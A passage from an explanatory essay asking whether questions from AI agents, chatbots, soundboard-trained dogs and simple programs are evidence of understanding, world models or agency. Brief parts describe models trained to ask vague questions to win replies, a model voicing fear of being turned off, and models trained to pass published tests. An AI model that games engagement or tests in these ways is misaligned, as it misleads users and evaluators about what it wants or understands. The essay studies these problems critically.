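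The answers helped a good deal, but the agents were poor at noticing when they needed one. Huang and colleagues found that newer models almost always recognised that something was missing from short logic puzzles. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A puzzle is supposed to contain every fact needed to solve it, but a description of a programming task always leaves things out, and the agent has to judge which omissions matter.

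A question also helps only if the user can answer it. Someone who knows only that a button doesn't work can't say which line of code causes the fault. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this with 700 incomplete programming tasks, estimating how much each kind of missing information contributes to success and comparing questions that users can answer with questions they can't. One module asks the questions and another does the programming, so weak programming doesn't make a good question look bad.

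Some tests come close to telling the agent to ask. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents long tasks with missing details. Its instructions warn that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, then tell the agent to use a special tool "to ask the user for any missing details". The agent still has to work out whether anything is missing, so the test can measure that ability, but not whether the agent would have thought to ask without being told.

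Developers can observe agents in real use, where there is often no such reminder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

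Anthropic suggests that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Plan Mode, which has Claude agree on a plan with the user before changing any code, may also affect how often it stops to ask. Complex tasks may involve more steps, and so give Claude more chances to stop in each turn. To show that missing information was the cause, researchers would have to compare complete and incomplete versions of equally complex tasks.

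Claude sorted a sample of its own stops by reason. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% were to get a password or other access, and 11% were to get approval. Asking for a password is much like asking for a key, and asking for approval is asking for permission, but most of the other stops do seem to be requests for information. These include the choices, since only the user knows what the user prefers.

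A user's task prompted these questions, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Such training doesn't by itself stop a question from being spontaneous, any more than a child's upbringing does. A question fits the definition if nobody told Claude to ask on that occasion and no script supplied it. But these questions served somebody else's task, and Claude had learned to ask questions of this kind.

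### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents without giving them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its notes and previous output. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and never wrote first.

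The six models sent about 79 messages in 180 cycles, but some sent far more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 messages per run, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.3. GPT-5 and Grok 4 averaged about two each, and o3 averaged fewer than one. In one run, o3 spent its ten cycles inventing and debugging an algorithm based on ant colonies.

Some of the messages look very much like spontaneous questions. In one run, Gemini asked the operator about its purpose and environment and requested concrete examples of emergence. The exchange led it to distinguish the information it works with from the hardware it runs on, a distinction it included in a written description of itself. In another run, Opus asked the operator what the "win condition" of their interaction was. The operator replied that the game could not be infinite, "since I'm mortal", and Opus then wrote about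 how finitude gives things meaning.

These agents addressed someone who could answer, and the answers affected what they wrote next. It is harder to tell whether they needed the answers. A model writing an essay about its own existence can work almost any reply into it, whereas Claude Code will fail to log in with the wrong password.

The agents also had more prompting than the paper's title suggests. The software triggered each cycle automatically. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore and mentioned that it could write to the operator. Although nobody suggested a particular question, the setup encouraged questions.

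The models behaved in characteristic ways where the instructions left them a choice. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs turned into projects, and all the Opus runs turned into philosophical reflection. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation and doesn't take the behaviour as evidence of self-awareness. Some similarity between runs is also unsurprising because he ran the models at settings that allow little randomness, although Grok did something different each time at one of the lowest settings.

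In 18 runs, no agent requested new capabilities or complained about its tools, even though o3 couldn't run the code it had written. An agent with plans of its own might ask for better means of carrying them out. But the lack of requests is only weak evidence that these agents had no such plans, because they had only ten cycles and their instructions ended with "Enjoy!"

### Questions on Moltbook

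Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, looked like a much larger version of the same experiment. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion. If agents ask each other questions when people leave them alone, Moltbook would be a natural place to see them do it.

AI agents on Moltbook asked relatively few questions. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed 231,080 posts and counted a post as a question if its title contained a question mark. About one post in ten was a question (between 8.9 and 9.7 statements for every question). They checked a sample by hand and found the method fairly accurate, though it counted some rhetorical questions and missed phrases such as "I'm wondering if...".

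*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) found 2,305 questions and 26,378 statements in a smaller sample, and contrasts this with human forums, where questions typically outnumber statements by between two and five to one. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since people often go to a forum because they are stuck, while an agent may be on Moltbook because its owner wanted to see what it would post.

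The agents that did ask had little chance to use an answer. Chen and colleagues report that by mid-February, more than half of all posts received no comments, and 93% of comments were separate responses rather than parts of a discussion. An asker that needed an answer would normally come back, object to a bad one or ask again, as young children often do, but agents on Moltbook rarely did.

Most agents post because a timer starts them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a timer started the agent about every 20 minutes. Instructions in a file then directed it to reply to comments on its posts, find three new posts that interested it, comment on posts and write one of its own "if inspired". If the agent asked a question in one of those comments, the timer and the file had prompted the comment, and another agent's post had supplied the subject. The model determined the wording and, unless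 its personality file encouraged questions, whether to ask one at all.

Owners can also influence an agent's questions in other ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' files set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents. About 94% had changed their agent's setup, roughly two-thirds did so at least weekly, and just over half had given it material of their own. One owner interviewed for the study had given his agent material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs. He was surprised when it developed themes he had "never explicitly told it". If the agent had asked others about the souls of slugs, the idea would have come partly from him.

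An owner can also simply tell an agent to post something. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect this from timing, since an agent on a timer should post at regular intervals and a person should not. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

One agent might leave gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts, and another might leave gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation of 0.18 and the second 1.44. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and the rest in between.

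The middle group may contain many agents that nobody was steering from day to day. An agent that wakes up regularly but posts only when "inspired" will sometimes skip a turn. If it has the same chance *p* of posting each time, the CoV of a long series of posts is about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups would then have a CoV of about 0.87 with no human involvement. Random skipping can't push the long-run CoV above 1, so it doesn't explain most of the human-influenced group, although breakdowns and bursts of activity might explain some of it.

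A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own subjects either, because an owner can put a subject in the agent's files and let a timer trigger the posts.

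Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Readers often can't tell whether an agent wrote an individual post on its own. A security flaw in the early weeks let people post as any agent, and Lai and colleagues point out that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) likewise concludes that its data can't show whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. A striking question from Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about AI systems unless someone also has the agent's files and a log of what prompted it.

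### Assistants that write first

Personal agents can also contact their owners without waiting for a message. In its study of agents, Anthropic found groups that watched a user's email and flagged urgent messages, sent meeting reminders, or checked a computer system at regular intervals. Claude rated these among the most independent uses of its tools, at about 7.5 to 8 out of 10.

Each message still has a trigger, usually a timer, a calendar entry or an incoming email. Chen and colleagues quote an agent's description of its own routine, in which a scheduled job starts it every 15 minutes. The agent reads a plan, does the next item and records the result. When no items remain, it writes a new plan. Such an agent can set its own next task, but the schedule starts every session.

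Most of these messages are notices, but a question could easily arise in the same way. Suppose an agent reads an email saying a meeting has moved to the evening, and writes to its owner, "Do you still want the six o'clock train?" The owner hadn't written to the agent and may not have noticed the problem. To ask that question for the right reasons, the agent would have to connect the meeting with the train, realise that the owner's plans were now unsettled, and know that the owner was the one who could settle them.

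The agent's question can still count as spontaneous even though an incoming email prompted it. Events prompt people's questions too, as when a child sees the bathwater drain away. It matters more how much of the question was already in the agent's instructions. If the owner had written "whenever a meeting moves, ask me about my train", the agent was following an instruction, whereas if the owner had written only "help me with my calendar", it had to come up with the question itself. The owner could check by reading the instructions.

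## How question-asking can be produced without understanding

A computer can turn out sensible questions just by rearranging the words it receives. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that did this well enough to hold a typed conversation in the style of a psychotherapist. One of its rules looks like this:

(0 YOU 0 ME) → (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

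The left half is a template. Each 0 matches any number of words, so the template fits a sentence with "you" somewhere before "me". The right half specifies the reply, where 3 means "copy the third part of the sentence here". Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me".

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| User's sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |

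Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", Weizenbaum's program ELIZA drops "It seems that", copies "hate" into its reply and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle "It seems that you blorp me" the same way. Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days", and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

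To choose a rule, the program looks for keywords in the sentence and tries the templates listed under the most important one. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or reuses something from earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that their boyfriend made them come. Much later, the user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything "to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program probably found no keyword in "Bullies" and fell back on a stored sentence. If so, this question depended least on what the user had just typed, even though it looks the most spontaneous, as if the program had been thinking about the boyfriend and had just seen a connection.

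Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient. Some users took the program seriously enough to want to be alone with it, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* indicates.

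He also thought that a program stops seeming intelligent once someone explains how it works. That can't be a good test of understanding, since a complete explanation of a child's brain would also come down to many simple processes. The trouble with ELIZA is that nothing in it represents what the user has left unsaid or checks whether a reply answers the question. The user answered ELIZA's question about who else in the family took care of them by typing "My father". If the user had typed "My bicycle", the program couldn't have detected that anything was wrong.

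### Imitation, reward and hidden triggers

Language models are far more complicated than ELIZA, and some of what happens inside them may deserve to be called understanding. But they learn from text that contains people's questions without the ignorance and curiosity that led people to ask them.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, compares language models to butterflies. A predator that has learned to avoid the toxic monarch will also avoid the viceroy, which has similar wings. The viceroy's wing pattern is a poor sign of poison because it evolved to look like the monarch's. Schwitzgebel is mainly concerned with consciousness, but the argument also applies to questions. A stranger on a train who asks "Where did you grow up?" normally doesn't know the answer and wants to. The same question is a much less reliable sign of ignorance or curiosity when it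 comes from a system trained to produce what a person might say next.

The comparison can't show that the system lacks understanding. Schwitzgebel accepts that the viceroy may be toxic too, though we would need evidence other than its wings to know. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) warns that calling a behaviour "mimicry" assumes it is only imitation. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) raises the possibility that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour. Imitation therefore makes a question weaker evidence of understanding, but it isn't evidence against it.

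Training can also reward question-asking. If a company rewards its model whenever the user sends another message, and users reply to 50% of messages that end in a statement and 70% of those that end in a question (invented figures), the model will learn to ask more questions. The reward depends only on getting a reply, so a refusal to answer counts as much as an informative answer. A vague question that anyone can answer, such as "What do you think?", might get more replies than a question about something the model needed to know. Training on ratings of single responses may instead teach a model to answer without asking, so how curious a chatbot seems depends partly on what its developers chose to measure.

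Scripts and timers can make a prompted question look unprompted because the user doesn't see the prompt. If a phone app displays "How did you sleep?" at eight every morning, its owner will soon realise that it runs on a timer. The programmer could disguise this by having the app choose a random time and one of 500 questions. The questions would be harder to predict, but they still wouldn't reflect any interest in the answers. If the app used a language model, it could insert a hidden instruction to ask something personal whenever the user had been silent for ten minutes. The user would see a thoughtful question with no apparent prompt, and the wording might be new every time.

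### Clever Hans

The people watching can also contribute to a question without meaning to. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early twentieth century who seemed to do advanced arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. The questioners didn't know they were giving him a signal.

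People can cue questions in the same way they cued Hans's answers. Someone who expects a dog to ask where a family member has gone may glance at the button for "where", or hold their breath as the dog's paw comes near it. Cues can also be verbal. A user who tells a chatbot "You must wonder what my life is like" has supplied almost all of the question the chatbot then asks.

### Dogs that press buttons

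Since 2019, thousands of dog owners have bought buttons that play a recorded word when pressed. Typically, the owner presses the "outside" button and opens the door, repeating this until the dog starts pressing the button too. The best-known of these dogs is Bunny, a sheepadoodle whose TikTok account has 8.6 million followers. *Talking Dogs* (Włodarczyk, Harrison et al., 2024) quotes two of her apparent questions, "Dog Why?" and "Dog What Dog Is?"

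Researchers first had to find out whether such dogs connect the recorded words with anything. Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, tested 30 dogs at home, with precautions against the Clever Hans effect. One researcher covered the buttons with coloured stickers so that a second, who pressed them, wouldn't know which word each one played. The second researcher and the owner listened to music through headphones, and the owner also wore a sleep mask. After pressing a button, the second researcher stood still for a minute while cameras filmed the dog. Owners of another 29 dogs ran a similar test themselves. The people who later classified the dogs' behaviour didn't know which button anyone had pressed.

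When the word was "play", the odds of a dog directing its behaviour at its toys were about seven times the average for the three words tested. The result for "outside" and the door was similar. Words for food had no clear effect, perhaps because the dogs had already eaten or didn't expect a meal then. FluentPet, which sells the buttons, is listed among the study's affiliations, but the blinding makes it unlikely that anyone's hopes produced the result. The dogs had evidently learned what tends to follow some of the words. But people pressed the buttons in this experiment, so it didn't test what the dogs meant by their own presses.

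*Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) draws on 194,901 reports of button use by 152 dogs over 21 months. In 29% of the reports, the dog had pressed more than one button. For each dog, the researchers mapped which buttons it pressed together and compared the map with 1,000 random ones. Most dogs' combinations had more structure than chance would produce, although some dogs came close to random. Across all the dogs, certain pairs, such as food and play, were also more common than expected from how often each button was pressed separately. The buttons were in different places in each home, so accidental presses would be unlikely to produce the same common pairs.

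The evidence against imitation is weaker than the study's title suggests. How often a dog pressed a button had little to do with how often its owner did, but this comparison covered single buttons, not combinations. One of the most common pairs was the dog's own name with "want", although dogs seldom pressed either button otherwise. Bunny's owner, Alexis Devine, writes that she may respond to Bunny pressing only "beach" by demonstrating "Bunny Want Beach". If other owners do something similar, some dogs could have learned the pair from them.

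Neither study suggests that dogs ask for information. UC San Diego's *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows* lists "outside", "treat", "play" and "potty" among the most popular buttons, and a person can satisfy all of these requests without telling the dog anything. A dog could press "outside" deliberately without understanding that a word like "why" is used to ask for information.

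A dog could learn to press "why" without understanding the word. Włodarczyk and colleagues describe experiments in which pigeons pecked either of two keys four times in a row, which allows 16 different sequences. The experimenter might reward a sequence only if the pigeon had not used it in its last five attempts, and the pigeons learned to vary their pecking widely. Owners may be doing something similar when they greet every unusual combination of buttons with delight. Devine describes sometimes staying silent after a single press to encourage a longer sequence, then rewarding whatever comes next. Bastos and colleagues doubt that owners in so many homes would all have favoured the same combinations. That is a fair objection for pairs that many dogs share, but it doesn't rule out this explanation for an unusual combination from one famous dog.

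### Why a viral question is weak evidence

Most people know about these dogs from short videos. Włodarczyk and colleagues point out that viewers don't know what happened before or after a clip, and that editing sometimes removes long pauses. They discuss a video of a labrador called Copper, who presses "pool" and later "mad". Her owner explains off camera that the pool is broken. Copper sits calmly throughout and moves slowly, and both buttons are at the edge of the board nearest to her. Without the owner's commentary, viewers wouldn't guess that she was angry about a pool.

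Selective posting can make even random button presses look impressive. Suppose a board has 40 buttons, four of which are "what", "where", "who" and "why", and a dog presses two different buttons at random every day. The chance that at least one is a question word is 1 − (36/40 × 35/39), or about 19%, so the dog will produce about 70 such pairs in a year. If only one in 20 of those happens to suit the occasion, the owner will still have three or four clips to post, and people who see only those clips will think the dog always asks sensible questions.

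Generous interpretation can also make a string of words seem like a question. A sympathetic listener could hear "What is a dog?" in any of the six orderings of "dog", "what" and "is". The setting can also suggest a meaning. McGill University's *The Dogs That Speak* describes Bunny looking out of the window when the sun reappeared after the wildfires of September 2020, then walking to her board and pressing "is". Anyone who has just read about the wildfires is ready to take this as a remark about the sun, but on an ordinary morning the same press would probably have attracted no attention.

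Elizabeth Mann Borgese, who taught her English setter Arli to type in the 1960s, was careful not to read too much into what he typed. When Arli had a stomach ache, he typed "a bad a bad doog", which seemed appropriate. But she had often dictated those words to him, and she noted that "Arli go bed" would have looked just as pathetic.

Owners' reports share some of these weaknesses even when nobody is trying to entertain. In *Dog Button Communication*, Iľko, Peterková and colleagues (2025) concluded from users' experiences that dogs can form phrases of several words. But an owner who reports a phrase has already decided that the presses belong together. Owners also supplied the records of the 152 dogs, and they may have been more likely to open the reporting app after an interesting press. Bastos and colleagues think such selective reporting is unlikely to have produced the same favourite pairs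 across so many homes, but it could have if owners tend to agree about which pairs make sense.

The researchers are now filming some of the dogs continuously, and trained people are annotating the recordings. If a dog presses "where" just after a family member leaves, a full record will show how often it also presses "where" when everyone is home. It will also show what the owner was doing just before each press, and whether an answer made any difference to the dog.

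### The gaming problem

Dogs can't read, so they can learn to look curious only from the people around them, while a language model can learn it from everything people have written about curiosity. In an essay on YFile (2023), York University's news site, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the difficulty this creates the gaming problem. Their subject is sentience, the capacity to feel, and they begin with LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer it was afraid of being turned off. When a person says this, it is good evidence of fear, but LaMDA could have produced the same words without feeling anything, because its training data were full of descriptions of feelings that people find believable. Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive.

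The same problem arises with nonverbal behavior. Andrews and Birch give the example of a robotic patient that helps doctors learn how hard to press on a body. It measures pressure and displays the pained face a typical person would make. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person, but in the robot it shows only that the designers copied human grimaces.

This problem doesn't arise with wild animals. If an octopus nurses a wound, avoids the place where it was hurt and gives up food to escape something harmful, it hasn't learned to do so from a list of behaviours that convince scientists. Andrews and Birch argue that the best explanation for a long and varied list of such signs is that the octopus feels pain. If a wild ape somehow asked another ape where the food was, that would be impressive for the same reason.

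Animals trained to use words are an intermediate case. Andrews and Birch say that octopuses and crabs "have not been engineered to perform like a human", but Bunny has been trained to do something close to that. She doesn't know what would persuade a scientist that she is asking a question, but her owner has some idea what would persuade viewers, and can reward it. Human teaching therefore also weakens the evidence from a dog's "why", though less than training on millions of real questions and discussions of what they mean would weaken the evidence from a system's.

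### Don't children learn by imitation too?

Children also learn to ask by imitation and reward. They hear adults say "What's that?", try it themselves, and get an answer or attention. If their questions can still be evidence of understanding, it seems unfair to dismiss a language model's questions because it learned from people.

Schwitzgebel replies that we know enough about children to know that there is real meaning and intention behind what they say. This is true, but most of our confidence comes from evidence other than their questions. Children have human brains, they point and search before they can talk, and they grow up into adults who plainly understand questions. A toddler's first "What's that?" adds little to this evidence and could easily be a copied phrase. So the comparison with children shows that a creature can learn to ask by imitation and still understand what it is asking,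 but not that an imitated question is strong evidence of understanding, even in a child.

Older children's follow-up questions are better evidence. A four-year-old who rejects a poor explanation and asks again may have seen other people do the same. A language model can have much more to imitate, because its training text can include the question, the disappointed follow-up and psychologists' explanations of why such follow-ups suggest a wish for an answer.

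Asking the right question at the right point may require a grasp of what somebody doesn't know, but no wish to have the answer. A novelist writing a detective's questions has to work out what the detective doesn't know, while already knowing who committed the crime. A defender of the model might argue that copying can't explain a good question in an entirely new conversation, because the model has to work out what information is missing. That may well be right, and it would be a real achievement, but the model could be doing this as the novelist does, without wanting the answer.

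### How much one question should change one's mind

The loss of evidential force can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the question if the asker understands, divided by the probability of seeing it if the asker doesn't. "Understands" could mean, for example, that the asker has noticed a gap in its information and wants it filled. The ratio determines how far the question should change someone's opinion:

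odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system understands, or odds of 1 to 9. If the system's question is 1.2 times as likely with understanding as without it, the odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. If the question is 12 times as likely with understanding, the odds become 12 to 9, or about 57%.

It may help to picture 1,000 systems, 100 of which understand.

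| | Question that is easy to imitate | Question that is hard to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with understanding that ask it | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Systems without understanding that ask it | 450 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 | 60% ÷ 5% = 12 |
| Share of the systems asking it that understand | 60 of 510, or about 12% | 60 of 105, or about 57% |

Systems that understand ask the question equally often in both columns. The evidence is weaker in the first column only because many more of the systems that don't understand ask it too. Even there, the question slightly raises the probability that a system understands, so it would also be a mistake to treat the question as evidence of mere mimicry.

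Viral clips have a ratio close to 1 for a different reason. Suppose a dog with no grasp of questions has a 1% chance each year of producing a striking one on camera. A thousand such dogs would produce about ten clips a year, and a year with none would be extremely unlikely. So people would see such clips whether or not any dog understood what it was asking.

Publishing a test can move a question from the second column of the table to the first, because later models may learn from descriptions of the test, including examples of a successful response. Developers may also train their models to pass it. Andrews and Birch make this point about their own essay. They imagine a chatbot that is supposed to write an advertisement for a soldering iron but instead keeps talking about its own misery. They note that their article will soon be in training data, so a model that later produced the same speech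 might only be repeating it.

Systems that do understand may also become more likely to pass, but passing would still be weak evidence of understanding. If half of the systems without understanding pass, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, because at most 100% of the systems with understanding can pass. Someone who was 10% confident that a system understands would then be at most 18% confident after it passed.

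Collecting more questions of the same kind doesn't help much either. Ten independent questions, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and would raise a probability of 10% to about 41%. But ten questions from one model aren't independent if the model learned to produce them all from the same training. In that case, the questions after the first few may add almost no evidence.

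The Premacks published their missing-meal scenario decades ago, and a language model given a written version could probably produce "Where is my food?" easily. A chimpanzee can't read about the scenario, but its trainers can, and they may start teaching it to press "where".

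## Testing whether a question reflects a world model or agency

The argument from asking to understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system asked someone for a fact without anyone prompting it.
2. A system does this only if it has registered that the fact is missing, wants it, and takes the other party to have it.
3. A system can do all of that only if it has a world model in which the fact could turn out in more than one way, and goals that the fact would serve.
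4. Therefore, the system has a world model and agency.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be false. Timers, hidden instructions and helpful owners often make the first false. ELIZA is a counterexample to the second, because it asked a user who else in the family took care of them without registering that anything was missing. If the second premise says only that systems *usually* ask for these reasons, the conclusion is only probable, and how probable depends on how often systems ask without such reasons.

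Some quite simple programs have a real gap in their information, pick a good question and learn from the reply, yet understand very little about their subject. They count against the third premise, that a system that does all this must understand something about its subject, though this premise seems natural and is less obviously wrong than the first two.

A creature can model its surroundings without ever asking about them, so people are also mistaken when they infer from an ape's failure to ask questions that it doesn't understand much. Asking requires a way to communicate and somebody worth asking, neither of which is needed for a world model. Sherman the chimpanzee worked out which container held the marshmallow by seeing that the other four were empty, without asking anyone. MuZero, the game-playing program, learns a model of how its game works and uses it to plan, but has no way to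 ask questions.

### A program that asks well and understands little

Suppose a fruit company wants a program to tell ripe pears from unripe ones. It has measured the colour and firmness of 10,000 pears, but only an expert can say which are ripe, and her time is expensive. Active learning, a standard method in machine learning, lets the program choose which pears she looks at:

1. The expert labels a few pears picked at random.
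2. The program fits a formula to those labels, which gives every other pear a probability of being ripe.
3. It finds the pear whose probability is closest to 50% and displays "Is this pear ripe?"
4. It adds her answer to the labels, refits the formula and goes back to step 3.

If three pears have probabilities of 97%, 52% and 8% of being ripe, the program's uncertainty about them is 0.19, 1.00 and 0.40 bits, so it asks about the second. Choosing questions this way can greatly reduce the number needed. In the simplest case, ripeness depends only on whether a pear's firmness is below some cut-off, and each answer settles about half of the pears still in doubt, so the program needs at most 14 questions to sort all 10,000.

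The program identifies a gap in its information, chooses an informative question, puts it to an expert and uses the answer. But it has only two numbers for each pear and a formula. It can't predict what will happen to a pear on a sunny windowsill, and if the company replaced the measurements with the sizes and densities of tumours, it would ask questions in exactly the same way. It also can't distinguish missing information from a question with no settled answer. If the expert calls pears of a certain firmness ripe about half the time, the program will keep asking about them, much as a badly designed curious agent keeps tossing a coin.

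Someone who knows how the program works could fairly disqualify it because a programmer scripted its question. An onlooker would see only that it asks about difficult pears but not easy ones, and that it improves with each reply.

The formula could also be called a very small world model, since the term is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used it for models that predict the effects of actions, for video generators and for learned simulators, among other things. But a formula that identifies which pears are ripe now doesn't predict how anything changes, so it isn't the kind of model an agent could plan with.

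### What success at many goals proves

A mathematical result gives a much better reason than question-asking to think that an agent has a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximate record of the probability that doing action *a* in situation *s* will lead to situation *s′*, for every *s*, *a* and *s′*. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals with several steps, an observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices alone.

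The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot might often have to push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. To find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects this figure, the observer gives it a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press the left button now and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times in its next 20 pushes, or press the right button and succeed if the door opens more than *k* times.

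When *k* is 13, a robot that bets on the likelier outcome presses the right-hand button, because the door has about a 61% chance of opening more than 13 times. When *k* is 14, it presses the left-hand one, because the door has about a 58% chance of opening 14 times or fewer. The observer sees the robot switch at 14, divides 14 by 20 and gets 70%. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes recovers the whole record.

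Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem limits how wrong the reconstruction can be:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability of the outcome, and *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate is δ (delta), so its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle only two-step goals, the error could be as large as 0.75, so the observer learns nothing. With 51 steps the error is at most about 0.11, and with 501 steps about 0.03.

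The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, the probabilities never change and the agent sees everything. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average.

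The assumption that the agent sees everything makes the theorem hard to apply to question-asking, because an agent that can see the whole situation never has to wonder where the food is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that the random ones fail less than half the time by the theorem's measure. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem stated.

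Asking a question falls far short of these conditions, because it is a single act and the theorem requires success at many goals that each take several steps. A system could ask excellent questions and still fail at everything it tried to do with the answers. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about how the world works can be recovered from an agent that is only good at achieving goals on the next step. A chatbot that asks questions because questions get replies could be such an agent.

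An agent might instead succeed at everything by asking a knowledgeable person what to do before each move, and obeying. Most of the world model would then be in the person. The theorem doesn't imply that such an agent has its own model, because the bets in the proof force the agent to choose on its first move, before any advice could arrive. A test of question-asking needs a similar way to find out what the agent can do by itself.

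Where the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. As they note, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

### Exploring a world with nobody to ask

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well an AI system can work out an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. According to the Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and each must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

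A player that presses a key just to see what moves is seeking information, and on Friedman's view it is putting a question to the game, though it isn't asking anyone. The scoring rewards players that find things out quickly, since each level's score depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

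When the games came out, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores for the newer models below.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
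| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, so the gap between the columns reflects how much worse a model performs with only its notes. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

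GPT-6 Astra's notes look a lot like a world model. They record where objects are, how they interact and what has to happen in what order. In one test where it could also write code, it built a program to track the guards patrolling a maze and another to check its predictions against what happened. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a different agent that tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of action, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. That agent scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. Much of asking good questions is keeping track of which possibilities are still open, and this agent does that without having anyone to ask.

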